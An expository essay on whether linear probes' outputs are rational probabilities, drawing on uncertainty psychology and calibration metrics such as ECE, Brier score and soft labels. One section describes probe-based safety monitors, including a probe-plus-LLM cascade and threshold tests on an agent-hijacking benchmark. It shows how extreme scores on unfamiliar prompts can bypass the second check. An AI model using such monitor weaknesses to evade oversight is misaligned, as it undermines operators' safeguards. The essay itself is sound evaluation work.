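# Are probe outputs rational probability judgements? Calibration, extreme predictions and sensitivity to evidence when labels are fuzzy

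## What a probe's probability is and what could make it rational

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal values of a neural network to predict whether an input falls under some concept, such as whether a picture shows a fruit, a statement is true, or a request to a chatbot asks for help with a cyberattack. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, use probes to find out which concepts a network's internal values carry information about. AI companies use them on deployed systems as monitors that take little compute to run. For each input a probe gives a number between 0 and 1, and most people who see 0.9 will take it to mean that the input very probably falls under the concept. Whether that reading is justified depends on where the number came from and on what we require of a probability.

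### From activations to a number

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers from the list before it. The list at one chosen layer is the input's *activation*, a vector (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) that often has thousands of entries. Most probes are linear. They have one weight for each entry and a constant b, and they form the weighted sum

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b.

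Since z can be any number at all, the probe then applies the logistic function,

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

which turns a sum of 0 into 0.5, a sum of 2 into 0.88 and a sum of 4 into 0.98, and never quite reaches 0 or 1. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a probe of this kind for Google's language model: it averages the weighted sum over all the word pieces of a prompt, and it triggers a safeguard when the logistic output passes a chosen threshold.

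To train the probe, someone labels a set of inputs 1 (falls under the concept) or 0 (does not), and an optimisation algorithm searches for the weights with the smallest total penalty. The penalty on an example is −log p if its label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if its label is 0, so an output of p = 0.99 incurs a penalty of 0.01 if the label is 1 and 4.6 if it is 0. This gives some reason to hope that the probe's outputs will match the frequencies of the labels. If 60% of many identical inputs are labelled 1, their average penalty is smallest at p = 0.6. But real training sets contain few identical inputs, and often few inputs of any kind.

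The logistic function does not fix that. It turns any number into one between 0 and 1, including a sum with random weights or a temperature reading. Suppose that two inputs have sums of 0.2 and 0.4, which become 0.55 and 0.60. If every weight and the constant were multiplied by ten, the outputs would be 0.88 and 0.98. The inputs would keep their order, and each would stay on the same side of 0.5. The usual measures of a probe's quality, accuracy and AUROC (the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one), are therefore the same for both probes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested a probe on medical statements and found that it ranked correct statements above incorrect ones, although its raw outputs were no guide to the probability that a statement was correct.

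### The olive and the blicket

A number can be right or wrong as a probability only if it is the probability of something. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with people's judgements about what counts as a fruit. About 60% of people say an olive is a fruit, compared with 72% for an avocado, 53% for a pumpkin and 40% for an acorn.

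These figures go back to McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural categories* (1978), in which thirty Princeton students judged 540 item-category pairs in two separate sessions. The students agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers on clear members (a chair as furniture) and clear outsiders (a cucumber as furniture). On items in between, such as bookends as furniture, they disagreed with one another and frequently changed their own answers between sessions. So the split over the olive probably doesn't come from two camps with two fixed definitions. Nor is it mere carelessness, since Hampton's reanalysis of the data, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, found that the chance of a "yes" follows an item's typicality along a fairly regular curve. Hampton traced the systematic deviations from this curve partly to the effect of unfamiliar items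 on the typicality ratings.

The *ground-truth probability* of an input is the actual chance that it receives a positive label. *Label fuzziness* means that this chance lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the labels come from people like those students, the ground-truth probability for the olive is about 0.6, and an output of 0.6 is not an error. This estimate comes from thirty people, so it has a standard error of roughly nine percentage points. The definition also depends on how one treats disagreement between annotators. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) recounts that the classic approach treats conflicting annotations as noise around a single answer that the analyst can recover. More recent work keeps the spread of answers as a probability, called a *soft label*. On the classic view, the best output for an olive would be 0 or 1,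 and 0.6 would be a weakness of the probe.

Suppose someone sees an olive in a martini glass and hears it called a "blicket". Wang and colleagues suggest that the person might be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is also a blicket, though this figure is illustrative, not measured. The word might mean "olive", or it might apply only to things that belong in cocktails, but there is no reason to think its boundary is vague. A few more examples would settle the question, whereas asking a thousand more people whether olives are fruit would only give a more precise estimate of the share who say yes.

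The fruit example involves *aleatory* uncertainty, which here comes from label fuzziness and is not removed by more observations. The blicket example involves *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from too little evidence and shrinks as observations are added. The standard survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may answer 0.5 in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

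They also show that a single number can hide the difference, since two observers can give the same probability but should revise it by different amounts after the same observation. Suppose one observer knows that a coin is fair. Another knows nothing about the coin and treats every bias α between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so the probability of heads is the average ∫α dα = 1/2. Both give 0.5. If the coin then lands heads, Bayes' rule keeps the first observer at 1/2 but moves the second to 2/3. After ten heads in a row, the second would be at 11/12, while the first would still be at 1/2.

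The same contrast applies to probes. The probability that a probe gives for a positive label is its *judged probability*. An ordinary linear probe has one set of weights, so its judged probability is the output of a single classifier. A probabilistic probe, such as the one Wang and colleagues propose, keeps a range of possible classifiers and averages their outputs to get its judged probability, much as the ignorant observer averages over biases. The spread of those outputs is a separate sign of how much evidence the probe has.

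The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one holds fixed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even a coin toss becomes predictable for someone who knows the coin's full physical state. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly once the analyst adds a second. A probe's features are the activations at the chosen layer. If that layer drops whatever detail distinguishes a lemon from a lemon-shaped soap, the two have the same activation, and the best a probe at that layer can do is output the proportion of lemons among such inputs, even if a human annotator would easily tell them apart. It is safest to call a probe's uncertainty epistemic only if more labelled examples would reduce it with the network and the layer held fixed.

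Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, are more sceptical about the whole division. They describe a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, one of which puts the chance of a positive label at 0 and the other at 1. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means how many remain. They also cite measurements in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty, across a range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. That is a good reason to distrust a probe's separate figures for fuzziness and ignorance until they have been tested. It seems a weaker reason to give up the distinction, since the fruit and the blicket plainly need different remedies.

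### Three standards for a rational number

Philosophers have long disagreed about which norms a rational degree of belief must satisfy. In *Calibration for Epistemic Causality*, Williamson (2019) groups the proposed norms by whether they come from the structure of belief, the available evidence, or the lack of evidence, with a further group for norms about revising beliefs over time. The first three groups give three standards for probes.

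One standard of rationality is *coherence*, agreement with the axioms of probability. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to 1, and "a green olive" must not be more probable than "an olive". A common argument for coherence is that anyone who bets at incoherent odds can be made to lose money whatever happens, and coherent odds prevent this.

Another standard is agreement with ground-truth probabilities. Under Williamson's norm, if the evidence establishes that the chance of something is x, one should believe it to degree x. Someone with no evidence about the chance doesn't violate the norm by getting it wrong. People who test probes usually drop the condition and compare the output with the true probability, whatever the probe's training set contained. This is a fair test of whether the output is fit for use, but a probe can fail it even if it handled its evidence correctly.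 Wang and colleagues therefore expect a probe to match the ground truth only when it has a good deal of evidence.

The remaining standard is that probabilities should be proportionate to the evidence. In *Objective Bayesianism*, Williamson allows degrees of belief near 0 or 1 "only where they are forced" by the other norms. Wang and colleagues take a similar idea from the psychologists Craig Fox and Gülden Ülkümen. They call it irrational for a probe to make an *extreme prediction*, a probability close to 0 or 1, when it has little information about the label. A probe has *evidence-sensitivity* if its judged probabilities become extreme only with enough relevant observations.

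This last standard is the most open to dispute. Subjective Bayesians, who accept a wide range of starting beliefs, tend to reject strong versions of it. Some settle for the mild rule that one should reserve probability 1 for what follows logically from the evidence. Someone who already knows that names for foods seldom depend on the glass could also reasonably be quite sure about the blicket after a single example, so evidence-sensitivity cannot require every probe to stay near 0.5 until it has been trained on some fixed number of labels. It does require an extreme output to rest on observations or defensible prior assumptions, not on an accident of the fitting procedure.

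An invented example shows how the standards differ. Suppose the ground-truth probability of the label "fruit" for a certain olive picture is 0.60, and three laboratories each fit one probe for "fruit" and a separate one for "not a fruit".

| Laboratory | Labelled pictures | "Fruit" | "Not a fruit" | Coherent? | Matches the truth? | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | yes | no | no |
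| B | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes | no, off by 0.10 | yes |
| C | 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.48 | no | only for "fruit" | yes |

Laboratory A's numbers sum to 1, but they are badly founded. If the picture had shown an apple, 0.98 would have been close to the truth and just as badly founded. Laboratory B's estimate is inaccurate, but it is hard to see what other estimate two pictures could justify. Laboratory C has the best estimate for "fruit", but its numbers sum to 1.08. A gambler who paid 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the label is "fruit", and 0.48 for a ticket worth 1 if it is not, would spend 1.08 to collect exactly 1.

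### The concept, the examples and the network

Wang and colleagues show that when a probe outputs about 0.5 for picture after picture, it is unsafe to conclude that the network does not represent the concept, though they grant that this is the natural inference. People may disagree about the concept, in which case 0.5 is the correct output, or the probe may have had too few examples to find a pattern that is there.

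The fuzziness of a category and the limits of a probe's training data have little to do with whether the network itself is uncertain. Suppose a language model answers "yes" 99 times out of 100 when asked whether an olive is a fruit. A probe fitted to ten thousand human labels can still output 0.6 for the olive without contradicting the model, because the labels record what people say. More annotators would give a better estimate of how fuzzy "fruit" is, and more labelled examples would improve the probe. To learn about the network's own uncertainty, researchers need a different target, such as whether the network answered each question correctly.

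Even that target is not enough. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) notes that such a probe fails if all the training questions are easy for the network or it has memorised them, since the training set then contains no activations from an uncertain network. It is also unclear whether the relevant signals are separate inside a network. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) uses ambiguity to improve a model's confidence estimates but does not explicitly contrast representations of ambiguity, uncertainty and difficulty. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses probes corrected for calibration, but still describes their probabilities as estimates of how far a model's representations support a statement, and does not claim to observe a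 unique degree of belief inside the model.

### Thresholds and stated confidence

Extreme scores have practical consequences when a probe is used as a monitor. Kramár and colleagues pair their probe with a slower and more expensive language model in a cascade. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. The language model decides only when the score falls in between. In one comparison, the system consulted the language model on 8% of prompts and had a lower error rate than either component alone, although the error bars were wide. The system saves time and money by acting on extreme scores without a second check. But a prompt unlike anything in the training set can still produce a large positive or negative weighted sum, and hence a score near 1 or 0. The language model then doesn't check the prompt, even though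 the probe has the least evidence about prompts of this kind.

An operator can choose a threshold by testing it on held-out cases, without treating the score as a probability. The operator then doesn't need to know what a score of 0.9 means, but still needs evidence that the threshold will work on new cases. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tried this approach on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

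Gao also calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold's false alarm rate is at most 5%. This is because a threshold with a true rate of 5% would raise no false alarms on 59 such cases with probability 0.95⁵⁹, just under 0.05. For a 10% limit, the minimum is 29. A second agent benchmark supplied only 23 harmless cases, so Gao's procedure set no threshold for it.

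## How people tie confidence to knowledge

Wang and colleagues' rule against extreme predictions on little evidence goes back to Fox and Ülkümen's (2011) book chapter *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, which discusses how the probabilities people give relate to how much they feel they know. The chapter opens with the 2011 American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, which involved both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. President Obama said afterwards that the evidence of bin Laden's presence amounted to "a 55/45 situation", and that even a well-planned operation can go wrong by chance.

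### The diagram

Fox and Ülkümen plot both kinds of uncertainty on one diagram. The horizontal axis is *subjective knowledge*, or how knowledgeable a person feels about the question, which researchers can measure by asking for a rating. The vertical axis is the person's judged probability of an event. For a yes-or-no question it runs from 1/2 to 1, since a probability below 1/2 for one answer is a probability above 1/2 for the other.

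Someone who knows nothing and answers 1/2 is at the lower left, the point of ignorance, and someone who knows everything relevant and answers 1 is at the upper right, the point of certainty. A person who knows that a coin is fair also answers 1/2, but belongs at the lower right.

Questions of pure fact, such as whether Oslo is further west than Venice, lie on a diagonal line from ignorance to certainty. Fox and Ülkümen suggest that when people have to give a probability for such a question, they substitute their feeling of confidence. Questions that involve chance lie below the diagonal. A football fan may be sure that Norway has a better team than Sweden and still give Norway only a 60% chance of winning a match.

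Above the diagonal, people give an event a high probability while feeling they know little. Fox and Ülkümen call these judgements "less coherent". They describe the extreme corner, where a person is sure of an event but feels completely ignorant of the subject, as "blind faith or superstition". A probe that outputs 0.98 after two training examples looks like a mechanical version of this.

The word "coherent" is misleading here, since a superstitious person's probabilities can still satisfy the axioms. Fox and Ülkümen describe the framework as a "conceptual model" and do not derive the fault from any axiom. They use the framework to make predictions about people, mainly that people judge probabilities more extremely as their subjective knowledge grows. Earlier experiments they cite fit this prediction. When people had to divide their belief among n possibilities, their answers were biased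 towards 1/n, and the bias was stronger in those who said they knew less.

### Strength and weight

The economist John Maynard Keynes separated the direction of evidence from its amount. In *A Treatise on Probability* he observed that new evidence can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion but always increases the *weight* of the argument, because the conclusion then has a more substantial basis. He also thought that we can compare the weights of two arguments only in a limited set of cases.

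Psychologists later tested whether people take the weight of evidence into account. *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) distinguishes the *strength* of evidence, how far it leans to one side, from its *weight*, how much of it there is and how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, strength is the warmth of the praise and weight is the credibility of the writer. Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), a report to the US Air Force's research office, contains a full draft of the article.

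In one experiment, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that was known to land on one side three times out of five. They did not know which side. They saw the results of various numbers of spins and gave the probability that the coin favoured heads, with a $20 prize for the most accurate student. If both directions are equally likely at the start, each head multiplies the odds of a heads bias by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. After h heads and t tails in n spins, therefore,

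log odds = (h − t) × log 1.5 = n × (h − t)/n × log 1.5.

Here n is the weight of the evidence and (h − t)/n is its strength. Under Bayes' rule the two count equally, so doubling the number of spins has the same effect as doubling the lean. Any sample with five more heads than tails warrants a probability of 0.88, whatever its size. The students' answers were very different:

| Heads and tails | Spins (weight) | Lean (strength) | Bayes' rule | Median answer |
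|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.925 |
| 7 and 2 | 9 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 11 and 6 | 17 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.645 |
| 19 and 14 | 33 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The students were slightly overconfident after five straight heads and much too cautious after 33 spins with mixed results. They paid attention to how lopsided the sample looked and gave too little weight to its size.

Griffin and Tversky found a similar failure in a more natural setting. Students interviewed a stranger for five minutes, then predicted how they and the stranger would each behave in a game where players could cooperate or betray each other. They were almost as confident about the stranger as about themselves (83% versus 84% on average), although they knew far less about the stranger and their predictions were less accurate (68% versus 81%).

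The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations*, repeated the coin problem with 111 people at the University of Durham, using real dice and real-money bets. Participants again responded more to strength than to weight. But among samples that warranted the same probability, answers to the smallest, most lopsided sample and the largest, most even one differed by an average of 6.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 in the original study.

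Antoniou and colleagues also found no overconfidence after small samples. They estimated that after the equivalent of five heads and no tails, participants held a probability of 0.70, well below the correct 0.88. This estimate depends heavily on a correction for risk aversion, since a cautious person may refuse a bet they expect to win. Without the correction, the estimate from the same bets is 0.93. The claim that people underuse weight is therefore fairly well supported, but it is much less certain that small samples make them overconfident.

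### Knowable events and chance events

People also respond to the kind of uncertainty they think they face. Fox and Ülkümen describe an experiment in which children aged four to six tried to catch a coloured block that would come through one of two doors. When the experimenter had not yet drawn the block from a bag, most children put a tray under each door. When the experimenter had drawn it but kept it hidden, most put a tray under only one door, although they knew no more about its colour.

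Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, looked for a similar effect in adults' probabilities. They first asked 75 basketball fans about three upcoming professional games. For one game, some fans read only that the Chicago Bulls would play the Detroit Pistons on 21 March, while others read that the teams would meet on three dates, including 21 March. Both groups gave the probability that the Bulls would win on 21 March. Their answers were on average 0.21 away from one half in the first group and 0.14 in the second. The pattern was the same for the other two games, with averages of 0.19 against 0.15 and 0.14 against 0.09.

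Tannenbaum and colleagues think the list of dates reminded fans how much results vary from one game to the next. Their direct check did not confirm this, since the two groups gave similar ratings when asked how knowable or random a typical game is. They suggest the question may have been too general or the rating scale too short.

Their four main studies used ratings of this kind throughout. On a scale from 1 to 7, a high score meant that a participant saw the outcome as something knowledge or skill could predict, and a low score meant that they saw it as random. Three of the studies also measured how steeply people turn a given balance of evidence into a probability. Participants gave the stronger of two teams, or the warmer of two cities, a rating of 100 and rated the other in proportion. The model is

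odds = (strength of A / strength of B)ᵏ.

If A is twice as strong as B, then k = 1 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. With k = 2 the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 0.80. With k = 0 the probability is always 0.5.

| Study | Participants and questions | What differed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 college basketball fans, 28 tournament games | How knowable each fan thought the games were | Answers 3.7 percentage points further from 1/2 for each point on the scale |
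| 2 | 205 online participants, 12 topics | The topic | Correlation of 0.91 between a topic's knowability and its distance from 1/2, and of 0.88 between knowability and k |
| 3 | 199 online participants, which of two US cities was warmer | Average over a year or an arbitrary day | Yearly answers 4.8 points further from 1/2; k of 2.17 against 1.53 |
| 4 | 100 students, which of two US cities would be warmer on 1 July | An earlier task described as finding a pattern or as guessing | Answers 2.9 points further from 1/2 after the pattern task; k of 1.44 against 0.97 |

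In Study 2, 43% of participants gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1 when asked whether the Atlantic is bigger than the Indian Ocean, compared with only 2% when asked about a football match between Italy and Germany. Each topic had a single question, so an unusual question could have distorted its result, but a follow-up with 16 questions on each of three topics gave the same ordering.

Study 3 is a better-controlled comparison because the cities and the measure of strength stayed the same. Its participants were also right to change their answers. A city with a warmer year is not warmer every day, so the probability that it is warmer on a single day should be less extreme.

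In Study 4, everyone answered the same weather questions, so differences between questions can't explain the result. Students who had just searched a sequence of Xs and Os for a pattern gave more extreme answers than students who had been told that the sequence was random and that they should guess. It is less certain that the pattern search had this effect by making the weather seem more knowable, because the two groups' overall ratings of how knowable it was did not differ reliably. The students told to guess did give higher ratings on the part of the scale about randomness.

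Tannenbaum and colleagues call k "evidence sensitivity", which is easily confused with the evidence-sensitivity that Wang and colleagues want from probes. A person with a high k gives an extreme probability even when the evidence only slightly favours one side, however little evidence there is. A probe that did this would fail Wang and colleagues' test.

In the three studies where the researchers could score answers against what happened, participants who saw events as more knowable gave more extreme answers, which were less well calibrated but had better *resolution*, meaning that they more sharply separated events that happened from events that did not. In Study 1, calibration error rose from 0.002 in the quarter of responses with the lowest knowability ratings to 0.008 in the highest quarter, while resolution rose from 0.039 to 0.070. Neither the share of correct picks nor the overall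 error changed reliably.

Tannenbaum and colleagues say that the gain in resolution and the loss in calibration roughly cancelled out, but their estimates fit this only loosely. In two of the three studies the estimated gain was at least twice the loss, yet the overall error was, if anything, slightly higher. Extreme answers generally helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. Pulling every probe output towards the middle would therefore be a poor way to correct overconfidence. Tannenbaum and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who says 50% for every baseball game and is well calibrated but uninformative.

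These experiments mostly vary what kind of uncertainty people see, whereas the horizontal axis of the 2011 diagram is about how much they know. The evidence on that is thinner. Tannenbaum and colleagues use an extended model in which, for a question with two possible answers,

odds = (strength of A / strength of B)^(k′λ),

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and represents knowledge, and k′ is the steepness that remains once knowledge has been taken out. Suppose A is twice as strong as B and k′ = 2. A fully knowledgeable person (λ = 1) gives 0.80, a half-informed one (λ = 0.5) gives 0.67, and a completely ignorant one (λ = 0) gives 0.50 even though the evidence seems to favour A.

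According to this model, the more people know about a subject, the more it should matter whether an event seems knowable. Tannenbaum and colleagues found this pattern in two of their data sets, with p-values of 0.104 and 0.055, or 0.035 when combined. They call the result tentative, partly because they measured knowledge with only a single self-rating.

### From a description of people to a test for probes

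None of this shows that a machine should behave as people do. Griffin and Tversky's students were nearly as sure about a stranger as about themselves, so human practice gives only weak support to the rule that confidence should follow knowledge. People's ratings of their own knowledge are also a poor measure of it. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* reports two laboratory market experiments in which participants lacked the self-insight to stop trading when their judgement was biased. Those with strong but unreliable information systematically lost money to those with weaker but more reliable information.

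A probe has no feeling of knowledge to report, and the number of labelled examples in its training set is not enough to replace one. How confident one should be after a given number of observations also depends on which possibilities they have to distinguish. In another of Griffin and Tversky's experiments, students saw 12 spins of a coin and judged how likely it was to be a type that lands heads 60% of the time. Seven heads and five tails warranted a probability of just 0.54 if the only alternative was a fair coin, but 0.95 if the only alternative was a coin that lands heads 25% of the time. The students' median answers were 0.55 and 0.65.

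The right probability also depends on what one believed beforehand. Students in a further experiment learned that nine out of ten coins of a certain type favoured heads, then saw one land heads five times and tails five times. Those tosses give no evidence about the direction of the bias, so the correct answer was still 0.90, but the median answer was 0.60. This example counts against a rule that represents ignorance as a probability of one half. Similarly, if one prompt in a hundred asks for help with a cyberattack, a monitor with only that information should output 0.01, even though that is an extreme prediction.

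Background knowledge can also justify near-certainty after a single example, as it could for the blicket. A chemist who sees a pinch of a new, pure compound dissolve in water can be almost sure that the next pinch will too, because samples of a pure compound behave alike. Keynes (1920) argues in *Pure Induction* that repeated instances can strengthen a generalisation only if we already have some probability in its favour "from some other source". Someone with good reason to think that a category is clear-cut has such a source, and belongs near the point of certainty on the diagram, provided that "knowledge" includes what they knew before seeing the example.

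Griffin and Tversky could say that their students' answers were wrong because the instructions specified everything needed to calculate the right ones, namely the possible biases of the coin, how probable each bias was at the start, and the chance of heads under each. Judging a single probe output in the same way requires knowing which rules might connect activations to labels, how probable each rule was before training, and how fuzzy the labels would be under each. It also requires knowing which training examples are relevant to the new input, since a thousand labelled pictures of fruit may not help with a picture of a tool. Two researchers with different starting assumptions can therefore reasonably reach different verdicts on the same output of 0.98.

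Testing a probe on many concepts avoids some of this dependence. For example, a researcher might train a probe on two examples of each of 1,000 concepts and test it on one new input per concept. If the probe outputs 0.98 every time but only 750 of the labels are positive, the outputs are far too confident as a group, even though any one of them might have been defensible. Under the logarithmic penalty used to train probes, the average penalty is 0.99, compared with 0.69 for a probe that always outputs 0.5 and 0.56 for one that always outputs 0.75. The result holds only for concepts like those in the sample, so the researcher still has to choose them with some care.

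## Calibration when the truth is itself a probability

The test on 1,000 concepts compares many outputs with the share of labels that are positive. A probe does well on such a test if it is well *calibrated*, meaning that a fraction p of the inputs to which it gives probability p have positive labels. Much of the theory comes from weather forecasting. One day's weather can't show whether a 70% chance of rain was the right forecast, but a forecaster who says 70% on a hundred days should see rain on about seventy of them.

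### Scoring a set of predictions

Researchers who test classifiers usually report the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of positive labels there. With n predictions in total and n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average prediction in b − share of positives in b|.

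If a probe gives a probability of about 0.8 to 200 of 1,000 inputs, and 140 of those 200 have positive labels, that bin adds 0.2 × |0.8 − 0.7| = 0.02 to the expected calibration error. With more than two classes, a common variant compares the probability of the classifier's top choice with how often that choice is correct.

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score in 1950 that needs no bins. For a yes-or-no question, the *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. If an input has ground-truth probability q, its expected score is

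q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, so the expected score is lowest at p = q. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. The logarithmic penalty used to train probes is also one. The absolute error |p − y| is not, because for any q above one half its expected value is lowest at p = 1, so a forecaster scored this way does best by exaggerating.

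In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, divided the Brier score into three parts. Put all inputs with the same prediction in one group, and let group k have n_k inputs, prediction p_k and a share o_k of positive labels. If o is the share of positives overall, then

Brier score = Σ (n_k / n)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k / n)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which Tannenbaum and colleagues measured in sports fans. Resolution grows as the groups' shares move away from the overall share, and it lowers the score. The remaining term, o(1 − o), depends only on the labels, so no probe can change it. This term does not measure label fuzziness, though it is often called irreducible uncertainty. For a test set of 500 obvious apples and 500 obvious hammers, it equals 0.25 even though no label is fuzzy, and a good probe's resolution cancels all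 of it.

### Right on average, in groups, or on every input

A probe's outputs can match the ground truth on average over all inputs, on average within every group of inputs that get the same output, or on every input. Each condition is stronger than the one before.

Suppose every input has a ground-truth probability of 0.5, and a probe outputs 0.9 for half of them and 0.1 for the rest. Half the labels in each group are positive, so both groups are off by 0.4 and the ECE is 0.4. With all the outputs in a single bin, the ECE would be 0, because the two groups' errors are in opposite directions and cancel. The Brier score is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a probe that always outputs 0.5. In Murphy's terms, the probe has a calibration error of 0.16 and no resolution. An ensemble of linear probes behaves much like this in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments.

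A probe can also resemble the forecaster who says 50% for every baseball game. Suppose half the inputs have a ground-truth probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish between the two halves.

| Ground-truth probabilities | Outputs | Right on average? | Right in each group? | Right on each input? | ECE | Brier score |
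|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | Half 0.9, half 0.1 | yes | no | no | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| All 0.5 | All 0.5 | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | All 0.5 | yes | yes | no | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1, each where it is correct | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0.09 |

The two probes that always output 0.5 have the same ECE and Brier score, even though 0.5 is the correct probability for every input to one probe and for no input to the other.

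### Majority votes

When annotators disagree, the result of a calibration test depends on how the researcher turns their answers into labels. A common choice is a majority vote, which labels an olive 1 if 60% of people call it a fruit. A hundred such items would all get the label 1, so a probe that outputs 0.6 for each of them appears to be off by 0.4, while a probe that outputs 1 appears to be perfect.

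This is the main objection in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022), which tests it on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An "oracle" that outputs the exact share of annotators who chose each label had an ECE of 0.25 against the majority vote. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the task, had a lower ECE of 0.14, although its top choice matched the majority on only 74% of items. The oracle's top choice always matches the majority, so its ECE is 1 minus the average largest share, which must have been about 75%.

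ChaosNLI contains only items on which an earlier group of five annotators had disagreed, so the oracle would be less badly calibrated on ordinary data. The paper's title also overstates what this argument shows. If a researcher scored each item against one randomly chosen annotator's answer, the oracle would be well calibrated, so the problem is the majority vote, not calibration itself. And calibration to the majority vote is the right measure for someone who wants to know what most annotators would say.

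Baan and colleagues propose comparing the output with the annotators' shares on each item. For a yes-or-no question, their main measure is the distance between the output and the share who said yes. Temperature scaling, which makes all outputs more or less extreme by one fitted factor, cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but its average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced both the number of items on which RoBERTa was badly wrong and the number on which it was almost exactly right.

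### Soft labels in place of votes

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, suggests a smaller change. SMECE keeps the bins of ordinary ECE but replaces the share of positive labels in each bin with the average soft label. If 60% of annotators said yes to each item in a bin, a probe that outputs 0.6 for those items has an error of 0. If all labels are 0 or 1, SMECE equals ordinary ECE.

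Leznik also claims that ordinary ECE is wrong whenever the target is a probability, and that more data only makes the wrong value more precise. This is correct if the labels come from thresholding the probability. In Leznik's simulation, each input is a number x between −3 and 3 with ground-truth probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ), and the label is 1 whenever this probability is at least one half. A model that outputs the exact probability has an average ECE of 0.115 with either 500 or 10,000 inputs, while an overconfident model has an ECE of only 0.039.

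The claim fails if each label is drawn at random, so that an input with ground-truth probability 0.6 has a 60% chance of a positive label. As the number of inputs in each bin grows, the share of positives approaches the average ground-truth probability, and ordinary ECE approaches the soft version. In the limit, ordinary ECE is 0 for the exact model and 0.077 for the overconfident one, which is the correct order. Sampling noise would still give the exact model an ECE of roughly 0.03 with 500 inputs and 0.007 with 10,000.

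Leznik acknowledges this limit early in the paper but later argues that the error persists even for random draws. That argument takes an input with ground-truth probability 0.51 and measures the absolute error between each output and its own label. This error is lower for exaggerated outputs, averaging 0.490 for an output of 0.99 and 0.500 for an output of 0.51. ECE, however, averages the labels in a bin before taking the difference. Among a thousand such inputs, about 510 have positive labels, so an output of 0.51 is off by almost nothing and an output of 0.99 is off by 0.48.

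Ordinary ECE is therefore usable when each input has one answer from a randomly chosen annotator, although the soft version is less noisy. A probe that gives the base rate for every input gets a perfect score on both versions, even though it doesn't distinguish between inputs. The Brier score also works with soft labels, as Leznik notes, and it is 0 only if every output equals its soft label.

Asking a few people to state a probability directly is a cheaper way to get soft labels than collecting a hundred answers per item. *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2024) compared five models on about 1,500 ChaosNLI items, once against the 100 votes and once against two or three people's direct ratings of how likely the second sentence was to be true. Both methods ranked the models in the same order. But one of the five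 had a random final layer, and the best two models had nearly the same average error against the direct ratings (23.6 and 23.1 on a scale of 100).

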